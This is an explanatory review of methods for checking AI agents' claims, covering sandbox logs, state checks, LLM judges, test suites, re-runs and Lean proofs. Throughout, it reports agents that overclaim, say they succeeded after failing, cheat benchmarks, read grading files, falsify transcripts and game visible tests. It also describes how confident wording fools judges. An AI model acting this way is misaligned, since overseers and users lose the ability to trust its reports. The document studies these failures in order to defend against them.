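*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published in November, describes one such test, which peralice calls very tentative. peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, and it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. Even while looking for cheating, peralice at first skimmed the flagged runs, believed the model's explanations and suspected that the graders had bugs. A closer look showed that the model had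 misdescribed its own code, giving slightly different numbers from the ones the code used. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 seems to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5, although it cheats less.

### Rewards for looking finished

The most plausible explanation for overclaiming is that training rewards it. Suppose a model has finished only part of a task. If it admits this, it earns a reward a, which is less than the full reward of 1. If it claims to have finished, it earns 1 unless the grader notices, which happens with probability q, and then it earns nothing. The false claim earns 1 − q on average, so it pays better whenever

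1 − q > a.

A grader who reads only a convincing final message will rarely notice a false claim, so q might be 0.1. Admitting that the work is unfinished would then be the better choice only if it earned more than 0.9, and few graders would give unfinished work that much credit. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has blamed its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

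They also suggest a different explanation, that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing the work from claiming to have finished it, and a model that had learned only to make the claim would look perfectly honest until it was given a tedious task. The evaluation group METR has found that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks, which fits both explanations. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either of them.

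The formula suggests two remedies. Developers can raise a by rewarding honest admissions, or raise q by giving the grader the trace as well as the final message. If the training tasks were too easy, neither remedy would help until developers added tasks hard enough that the model might stop early.

OpenAI tried the first remedy on GPT-5, a successor to o3. It trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, rewarded it for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced the kind of false claims o3 made. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs and were misleading in 93.6%.

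That is disappointing, but it doesn't show that the training failed. Nobody ran the benchmark on the same model without the training, so the rates might otherwise have been even higher. An impossible task also gives the model an obstacle to report, such as a missing file, so the training may not have taught it to admit that it stopped early when nothing prevented it from continuing, as when an agent reads only 75 of 100 files. A developer could test whether such training helps by training two copies of a model, rewarding admissions in only one, and comparing both copies' final messages with their traces on long tasks that they could have finished.

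## Sandbox logs and direct checks of the system's state

If an agent's command starts a script, the tool-call trace doesn't record what the script did and can't always show whether the intended change took effect. A sandbox log records much of what the script did, and a direct check of the system's state can show whether the change is there.

### What the operating system records

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a website. Each such request is called a system call, and a sandbox log is mostly a list of these calls. Unlike the trace, which the harness writes, the log comes from the agent's computing environment, so it also covers programs that the harness never handles.

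In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in small virtual machines that logged the system calls of the agent and of every program it started. One task was to find the invented references in a bibliography. The agent ran a short piece of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The trace has one entry for this lookup, while the log has 35 connections to Crossref. The agent then ran a script for searching Google Scholar. The trace contains the command and an error message, and the log shows that the script never contacted any website.

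This extra detail matters most when a script does something nobody asked for. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a doctored script that uploads the user's private keys and then performs the check the task called for. The trace shows a single command that finished successfully, while the log shows a program opening the key file and connecting to an unfamiliar site.

A log can also reveal problems that a check of the result alone would miss. The researchers took 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed and inspected summaries of the logs. In 16 of them, the agent had done something unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant website. In 15, it had reached the answer without using some or all of the guidance supplied with the task. In six, it had read the files used for grading.

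A log of system calls leaves out what the agent was trying to do. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a system log with a record of the same work from Langfuse, a tool for tracing AI applications. The log captured an unrelated program later reading a file that the agent had left behind, which Langfuse missed, but only Langfuse captured the prompts and the calls to the model. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of record for 4,047 agent sessions, some containing attacks, in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. Detection programs generally did better with both records than with either one.

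The log can be weaker evidence than the trace for a claim about what an agent read. If an agent searches 100 files for the word "password", the log lists all 100 as opened, even if only one matching line reached the model. The trace contains only that line. An investigator who suspects that an agent overstated what it read should therefore start with the trace, and use the log to check what the agent's scripts did.

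### A refund that timed out

A state check compares a system's current state with what should be true if the work succeeded. The comparison has to be specific. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds an invoice to a table. The check should confirm that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, because a check that only looked for the row would accept a half-finished entry.

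Suppose an agent handles complaints for an online shop and has to refund a customer $40. It sends the request to the payment company, no reply arrives, and after 30 seconds the harness returns "timed out". There are two possibilities:

| What happened | What the agent sees | Result of sending the request again | Refunds on the account now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | "Timed out" | The customer gets $40 | None |
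| The refund went through but the reply was lost | "Timed out" | The customer gets $80 | One, for $40 |

Wang (2026) points out in *Callability Is Not Operability* that two situations that look identical to the agent can require opposite actions, so even a better model can only guess which action to take. The trace contains the same error in both cases. A sandbox log may not help either, since it might show a connection to the payment company both times, and encryption would hide the data exchanged.

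The last column of the table differs between the two cases, so reading the account can show which one occurred. If the harness finds a $40 refund with the reference number that the shop attached to this request, the agent can truthfully report that it made the refund. The reference number matters because the customer may have received another $40 refund last week.

If no refund appears, the agent still shouldn't send the request again immediately. The payment company may be processing it, or the list may be a few seconds out of date. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let a check return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false". After an "unknown", the harness waits and checks again.

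Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to attach a unique key to each request and reuse it when retrying. If a shop repeats a refund request with the same key, Stripe returns the first result instead of making a second refund. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours. After that, a shop that still doesn't know the outcome should look up the refund and, if that doesn't settle it, contact Stripe before repeating the request.

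Often a much simpler check is enough. In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, had destroyed his files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent tried and failed to create a folder, then moved files as if the folder existed, and they overwrote one another. A report collected by the database cites Gupta's analysis that the agent never checked whether its command had worked. Listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have exposed the mistake.

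### Checking before trying again

Mansoor and colleagues tested how much such checks help when tools give ambiguous answers. They built a simulator with four kinds of fault:

- a request times out after the agent has sent it
- a change takes effect but isn't visible yet
- only part of a change takes effect
- somebody else has changed the record in the meantime

One model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, did two office tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Some agents retried after any error, while others had a wrapper, a layer of software around the tools, that checked the system's state first and retried only if the change was missing. There were 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method.

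| Task | Fault level | Runs with a duplicated action, retrying without a check | Runs with a duplicated action, checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| | High | 76% | 20% |

All six reductions are large. With 25 runs in each group, only four are statistically significant, although the paper's summary describes all six as significant.

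The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because the wrapper also used request keys like Stripe's, which the other agents were told to omit. A separate experiment on the customer task comes closer to isolating it. Agents that retried without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs and duplicated an action in 42%. Agents that checked but never retried did better, at 80% and 20%. Agents that checked and then retried if necessary were in between, at 72% and 28%. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that checking, rather than retrying, produces the benefit. That is plausible, but an agent that never retries also has fewer chances to duplicate an action. A fourth group that neither checked nor retried would have shown how much of the improvement came from the check.

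The results also show that a state check can cover too little. At the high fault level, agents that retried without checking succeeded on the customer task in 64% of runs and duplicated an action in 72%. These add up to more than 100%, so some runs counted as successes despite a duplicated action. The success condition printed in the paper covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, so a second welcome message would not make a run fail.

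Someone has to write these conditions for each task, and a check that reads old data will give the wrong answer. The simulator had only two tasks, so the size of the benefit on real services is unknown.

### Whether checks make final messages more accurate

Wang's experiments measured what agents reported at the end. The injected fault was a misleading tool reply that indicated success when the change wasn't there or failure when it was. Each comparison held the task, fault and model constant and varied only whether the agent could check the outcome.

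Across 144 matched pairs, the check reduced incorrect final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 18 to 38. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same evidence and could use it, but its reports were already worded cautiously enough to avoid these errors.

That caution is a point in the model's favor, but it can't replace the check. An agent that reports it couldn't confirm the refund has made no false claim, but somebody at the shop still has to look at the account. A model that is careful about one kind of uncertainty also may not be careful about others. In OverclaimBench, the GPT-5.6 models often hid the fact that they hadn't read some files.

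Wang also tested lost replies, as in the refund example. Tools that recognized a repeated request reduced duplicated actions by 57 percentage points. When Wang repeated the safety tests on a persistent database, the weaker tools produced nine duplicates and the better ones produced none. Wang caused all these faults deliberately, so the figures indicate how much a safeguard helps when a fault occurs, but not how often faults occur in ordinary use.

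### Evidence that no agent acted on

Recording more evidence won't prevent a failure if nobody uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions. For each run, an annotator read the whole record, identified the earliest error that led to the failure, and looked for anything that contradicted it before the run ended.

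In 68 runs (72%), the record already contained such evidence. In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. For example, one agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

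An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that kept the mistaken belief, then got stuck again.

The annotator was a language model, Claude, and the researchers had no human annotations of the same kind to check its judgments against. They compared its choice of the first error with a related human label, the step that decided the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs that had such a label. Hindsight may also have inflated the 72%, since contradictions are easier to spot in a run known to have failed. The study didn't look at successful runs, which may also contain ignored warnings. The figures are good evidence that agents overlook information available to them, but weaker evidence that acting on it would have prevented the failure.

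In 25 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This finding came from a text search of the original records, so it didn't depend on the annotator. People who had previously labeled these runs blamed an agent other than the lead agent for 21 of the 25 failures. A reviewer can therefore tell whether an agent wrote the final message only by looking for the step that produced it.

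*RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, found that agents also neglected visual evidence. They often claimed to have completed tasks that they had failed. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognized 70% of the false claims by Claude Code and 81% of those by Codex. Reporting failed actions to the agent only reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion from 87.5% to 81.2%. A robot can carry out every movement correctly and still leave a cup in the wrong place, so the check has to examine where the cup ended up.

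The annotator in the 95-run study judged that checking the agent's beliefs against the environment would have caught the error in 43% of the runs. This is an estimate, because nobody reran the tasks with those checks. None of the runs changed an outside system, so the study provides no evidence of how agents handle cases such as a refund whose status is uncertain.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

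METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 7% of the agent transcripts it examined contained falsified passages.

An agent should therefore have no access to the place where the log is written or stored. The watchman's clock followed the same principle, since the watchman carried it but couldn't open the case. Ideally, a recorder outside the agent's control immediately sends each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. AgentSpy copies its records out of the virtual machine only after the run, which is adequate for studying ordinary behavior but not for a log that has to withstand tampering.

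*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a further protection called hash chaining. Each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Receipts that the harness signs individually lack this protection. The end of a chained log could still be cut off undetected unless the operator regularly stores the latest hash elsewhere.

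Logs can lose entries by accident too. In the same paper's measurements, about 10% of records silently disappeared when two programs wrote to one file at the same time, and 31% when eight did. An investigator who finds a gap should rule out this kind of fault before accusing an agent of tampering or skipping work.

State checks need similar protection. If the agent can rewrite the check or the record the check reads, a pass proves very little. The harness should run the check itself, through an account that can read the data but not change it.

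### Volume, privacy and outside services

Recording the log slows the agent very little. Cui and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured an average slowdown of 2.9% with a similar tool. Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference, but with only ten runs of each kind per task, they could have detected only a large one.

Storage is also manageable. King and colleagues recorded about 3,500 system events in an average session. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a run with a thousand recorded events, at 512 bytes each, takes up about half a megabyte. A company with a million such runs a day would store about half a terabyte daily.

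Reading the log is the harder part. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that one typical action produces tens of kilobytes of raw system records, mostly of routine steps such as loading software libraries. It proposes comparing the agent's files before and after the action and showing a reviewer only the changes and the few events that matter. Zheng and colleagues' software merged 521 events from one attack into 37. Any such summary can omit an event that later proves important, so the operator should keep the original log for a while. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

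Detailed records also end up containing secrets. *Soei* (2026) searched the raw records of 45 agent sessions and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 entries, spread over 16 sessions. People wrote only 44 of these entries. The rest were the agents' own messages and commands, because agents repeat secrets they come across. Soei's software removes such strings before it stores anything. It reduced 76.1 MB of records, covering five months of one developer's work with agents, to a 15.2 MB log in which the same search found nothing.

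A filter of this kind removes only text that matches its patterns, so it can miss other private information, such as a customer's medical history in an agent's notes. It may also delete something an investigator later needs. Operators therefore have to limit who can read the log and how long they keep it.

The most serious gap is in checking actions on outside services. When an agent sends a payment, posts a message or changes a customer's booking, the sandbox log shows at most that the agent contacted the service. The service holds the record of what happened next. An operator can check that record only if the service allows it, and has to give the harness permission to read accounts that may contain far more than the action being checked.

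Some services offer no way to look up a past request. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that tool makers provide request keys, operation numbers and a way to check each operation's status. Until a service has something like this, the shop may have to call the company or ask the customer whether the money arrived.

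## Independent verifiers of an agent's claimed results

Traces, logs and finished files are only evidence, and a person or program still has to judge from them whether the agent's work is right. Companies that run thousands of agents can't pay a person to examine every result. They can instead have a model read the record, run a test suite, repeat the work or, for some mathematics, use a proof checker.

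| Verifier | What it looks at | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | The record of the run, such as messages and tool calls | Whatever the record leaves out or the judge overlooks |
| Test suite | How the finished work behaves on chosen inputs | Behavior that no test covers, and how the agent got there |
| Re-run | Whether the same steps give the same result again | A mistake in the steps themselves |
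| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |

### Agents that failed and reported success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) measures how often agents claim success after failing and how well LLM judges detect this. Its main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which agents from eight model families dealt with airline, retail and telecom customers played by another model. Software compared the final state of the system with the state that correct work would have produced. The agents had failed in 1,730 conversations.

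Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message. A failure counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission such as "I cannot". A message with only an admission counted as an honest failure, and one with both or neither was ambiguous. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. The rule can wrongly label a message a false success when the agent truthfully reports one finished step of a task that failed elsewhere.

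| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False successes, as a share of failures | 45% | 48% | 3% |
| Honest failures, as a share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% |

False successes made up about 6% of all conversations. Their share of each model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

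The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer could also act on the system and check it, while in the other two domains only the agent could make changes. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work will presumably say so before the agent claims success. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom is a single domain with 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways. Agents that fix phones may also use fewer of the phrases on the list, which would lower the figure too.

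A second set of data came from simulated everyday apps, such as email, payments and shopping. Here the agents wrote "success" or "fail" into a database when they finished, so nobody had to interpret their wording. They wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani also excluded two agent designs that never recorded a failure. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often current agents report success after failing.

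### Why the judges believed them

Advani compared judges by their AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each judge scores every run for how likely it is to have failed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

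Advani tested five judge models on a sample of 295 customer-service conversations, using several kinds of prompt, including some that gave the judge a checklist or asked it to go through the conversation turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 0.640, but only when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.576.

A judge can't tell a false success from a real one by the closing message, because both end with something like "your refund has been processed". That message is also the easiest part of the record to understand, while the contradicting evidence may be a single tool result or a call that the agent never made. The message therefore primes the judge to believe that the task succeeded. Three of the judges gave conversations failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the wording was confident than when it admitted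 failure, regardless of the actual outcome.

A small experiment supports this explanation more directly. Advani had a model rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to confidently claim success, and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. But confident wording can't be the whole problem, because the judges also did poorly without the closing message. Sonnet 4.5 reached only 0.632 when it also got the task's answer key.

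Simple text classifiers did better. They learn from labeled examples which words and two-word phrases tend to appear in false successes, and they run thousands of times faster than a judge. They scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks outside their training data. But a classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69, so a company would need labeled examples from its own business.

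On the app tasks, a classifier that read the sequence of calls scored 0.95 and the best judge scored 0.54. This gap is weak evidence that the classifier is better, because the app data contained no real successes. The classifier was separating runs where the agent claimed success from runs where it admitted failure, a distinction an operator can already see in the recorded status. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always "no", so a perfect judge that gave that answer with equal confidence each time would have scored 0.5.

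Advani also reports that if people reviewed the 10% of customer-service conversations that a classifier ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the paper's figures for recall and precision imply that about 45% of its sample were false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's. If 45 of 100 conversations are false successes, a reviewer who looks at ten can catch at most about 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the scores of 0.83 against 0.64 are better evidence that the classifiers were ahead.

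The classifier and the judges are both poor as the only safeguard. Half of the conversations the classifier flagged at that setting were false alarms, and rewriting the closing messages fooled it about as often as it fooled the judges. Advani recommends using classifiers to choose what to review and checking the system's state directly when more is at stake.

### A judge that caught a missing attachment

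Another evaluation from June 2026 gives a much better impression of LLM judges. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes tested whether three agents would finish 12 routine office tasks, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds, without sharing passwords, customer data or other sensitive information.

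In one run, an agent emailed a new employee that the handbook was attached. The judge checked the tool call that sent the email, found no attachment, and marked that requirement as not met. It also found that the agent had earlier acknowledged being unable to attach the file. According to Baek and colleagues, the judge generally caught false claims of this kind.

People then reviewed about a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the individual verdicts in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. Because the agents met most requirements, a judge that always answered "met" would have agreed with people more than 80% of the time, which is still well below both figures.

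The judges in the two studies answered very different questions. Advani's had to decide whether the agent had completed the whole task. The institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, as factual as they could make them. Given a criterion like "No API keys were disclosed in any email", a judge can work out which tool calls to open and what to look for there. A judge asked about the whole task can rely on a general impression, which a confident ending can easily sway.

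The standard of truth also differed. Advani compared verdicts with the state of the system, while the institutes compared them with the opinions of people who read the same record as the judge. If that record was misleading, the judge and those people could agree and both be wrong, so by the two-checker formula their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The judge models may also account for some of the gap. The institutes don't name theirs, and Advani's were well behind the best models of 2026. The specific questions probably mattered most, because Advani's judges had the answer key and a general checklist and still did badly. Nobody has run both methods on the same conversations. An easy test would be to write factual criteria for Advani's conversations and give them to the same five judges.

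Even specific criteria leave room for disagreement. One agent had to summarize a list of software issues and remove any sensitive data. It read only the titles and never opened the issues that contained the data. The judge gave it credit for handling the data safely, but the human reviewer said the run hadn't tested this.

### Verdicts on a shortened record

Judges often don't get the full record of a run. Long histories are expensive to process, so software may replace the early part with a short marker or summary, and a main agent may pass on only what its subagents reported. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (November 2026), Sheshanarayana and Goli tested how shortening the record affects verdicts. They gave seven models the full record of a run and then a shortened version of it, and looked at the verdicts that had been correct with the full record.

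| What the shortened record hid | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The separate steps inside a combined action | 31.0% |
| The steps of a subagent | 30.9% |
| The early part of the run | 20.3% |

A verdict counted as lost if it became wrong or if the judge no longer gave one. When the record hid the steps inside combined actions, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to list their evidence gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. They lost more verdicts in total, but an operator may well prefer them, because a missing verdict gives a person a reason to fetch the rest of the record.

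Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33%, adding the tools' names without their inputs or results recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the exact original steps recovered 74% to 83%. Most of the loss therefore came from missing evidence, but some came from inconsistent answers. The study started only from correct verdicts, some of which may have been lucky guesses.

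### Tests that accept wrong work

Persuasive wording in an agent's message doesn't affect a test suite, which only runs the finished program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The suite can miss errors that those inputs don't trigger.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Agents had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. A correct solution converts the password to text first. The test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches (proposed code changes) passed without the conversion. They would have failed on a password stored as a number.

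To find such gaps, the researchers had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to reject them. They ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. These patches came from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

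*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) looked for faults in each solution individually. One agent compared a solution with the task's instructions and wrote a test for anything that seemed to be missing. The test counted only if the solution failed it and the official reference solution passed it. A second agent then checked that the instructions required the tested behavior. Of 4,487 solutions that had passed their original tests, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test.

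That average depends heavily on DeepSWE, a set of tasks that supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 failures. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate was 7.6%, well below the 19.8% that Yu and colleagues found. The two studies covered different agents, but the stronger tests may also have rejected some correct work. Yao and colleagues argue that tests based on the reference solution can penalize choices the instructions left open, such as the exact wording of an error message. Yu and colleagues tried to remove such tests.

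*SWEPatchTest* (2026) distinguishes two faults in a test suite. It can reject correct patches because they differ from the expected solution, or it can check too little of the required behavior. Adding tests reduces the second fault but can worsen the first. Yao and colleagues ran into this problem when they reused tests written for one solution on others, a method that took fewer resources than the full audit. Only about half of its rejections matched those of the full audit, mostly because the instructions did not make the requirements clear.

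### When the agent can see the tests

Agents usually run the tests while they work and keep changing the code until everything passes. Passing those tests is therefore weaker evidence that the code works than passing tests the agent has never seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. For a database, the visible tests checked features such as joining tables and grouping rows separately. The hidden tests combined these features in a single query, as an ordinary user would.

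Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate, for example, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The study calls this gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent satisfied the measure without doing what the user wanted. Some agents did game the tests deliberately. But *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself prove reward hacking. An agent may have built each feature honestly but failed to make them work together. Either way, the gap matters to a user deciding whether to accept the program.

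A pass shows even less when the agent wrote the tests. *TensorBench* (2026) acknowledges that a pass then means only that the program and its tests are consistent. An agent that has misunderstood the instructions will probably put the same misunderstanding into both. Agents are also weaker at writing tests than at writing programs. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) found that six coding agents could build programs from specifications they couldn't write proper tests for.

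*SWE Atlas* (2026) describes the typical problem with agents' own tests. Tests for a function that deletes emails covered the function but checked so little afterwards that they would have passed even if it did nothing. A good test would delete two of three messages and confirm that one is left. An operator who accepts an agent's own tests as proof is relying partly on self-attestation. Tests from someone else are better, especially if the agent sees them only after it has finished.

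### The right result by the wrong procedure

A check of the final result can also pass when the agent broke a rule along the way. For example, if an airline agent skips a required authorization but changes the right booking, the database will still match the expected result.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such cases in an earlier version of the customer-service simulation that Advani used. They counted a success as "corrupt" if the agent had broken a policy, misstated one, misreported data, claimed an action it hadn't taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered.

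| | Retail: successes | Retail: successes without a violation | Airline: successes | Airline: successes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successful runs were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral ranked above Kimi on results alone but below it when violations were counted. But the range exaggerates how often agents broke serious rules, because leaving a question unanswered disqualified a run just as issuing a forbidden refund did. Policy breaches made up 35% of GPT-5's airline violations, and false statements about policy made up another 30%.

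A state check would have caught Advani's false successes, but in these cases the result was correct, and the violation could be found only in the record of the run.

The researchers used GPT-5 as a judge to review that record. It had the company's policy, the correct outcome and the full transcript, and it gave a separate verdict on each kind of violation. The researchers examined all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This fits the two safety institutes' experience that a judge does well with specific questions and a full record. But the researchers read only the flagged successes, so they can't say how many violations the judge missed. The judge was also assessing other runs by GPT-5, which may share its blind spots.

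### Running the work again

In a re-run, a verifier repeats the agent's steps, or runs its finished program, on a clean computer and compares the results with those the agent reported. Suppose an agent analyzes a shop's orders and reports an average delivery time of 41 hours. If its script gives 52 hours on a clean computer, the agent may have made up the 41-hour figure, or the script may have used a file that existed only in the agent's workspace.

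If the script gives 41 again, the number did come from the script, but the script may still be wrong. For example, it may leave out weekend orders, and it would then do so on every run. To catch that mistake, a second agent has to work independently from the raw orders and the original question. This takes about as much work as the original task, and two agents built on the same model may both leave out the weekend orders.

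Re-runs also help to check the tests. Yao and colleagues made three clean copies of each project, one with the agent's patch, one with the reference solution and one with no patch. Any test that passes on the unpatched copy would have passed even if the agent had done nothing, so it is not evidence that the agent solved the problem. Their method also leaves a test for every fault it reports, which anyone can run again without trusting the agent that wrote it.

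If a program makes random choices, its results can vary from run to run, so the verifier has to fix those choices in advance or run the program several times and see whether the claimed result falls within the usual range. Some work, such as issuing a refund, isn't safe to repeat, so a state check is better.

### Proofs that a small program can check

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves up to three of the variables and requires at least one of them to have a stated value. There are 2ⁿ possible choices of values. Under the hypothesis, every method needs exponential time in the worst case, growing at least as fast as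 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. The refutation is a method whose worst-case time falls below 2^(δn) for every such δ once n is large enough.

OpenAI's claimed result covers every possible list of conditions of every size, so no test suite could establish it. It needs a proof, and an expert reading a long proof can miss a gap. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the result came with a proof checked in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can verify it.

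A Lean proof spells out every step, and each step must follow from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. For example, the rules allow "12 is even" to follow from "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4". A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks the rules. Finding the proof may take an AI system days of search that nobody can follow, but the kernel needs only the finished proof. It doesn't process any explanation, so confident wording can't influence it. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and other people can write a second one and run the same proof through it.

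A retracted proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows what a proof checker such as Lean adds to human review. The conjecture says, roughly, that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, reports that they retracted it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one of its lemmas, or supporting results. Lean would not have accepted the proof until someone repaired that lemma.

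In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with an AI system. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have worked through it and understood it. The certificate settles whether the proof is valid, and the experts can explain why it works, which matters to anyone who wants to use its ideas elsewhere.

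### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose an agent defines a shop's balance as income minus spending in these numbers and proves that the balance never falls below zero. The proof is valid, but the shop can still go bankrupt. For the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, readers have to check how the formal statement defines 3-SAT and counts computing time. If a single step could do unlimited work, a fast method would be easy to find and would not refute the hypothesis.

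Checking that a result was translated correctly into Lean takes far less reading than checking the whole proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release of AI-generated mathematics that came with a list of its main results and where to find each one in Lean. A reader can confirm the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

The essay *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how its author and a fellow mathematician checked a company's claim in May 2026. The company had translated an AI-generated counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős into Lean. The two mathematicians read the translation and found that it proved exactly what the company said, namely that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. Someone who had heard only that the counterexample was "verified in Lean" might have thought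 that Lean had checked the deep theorem too.

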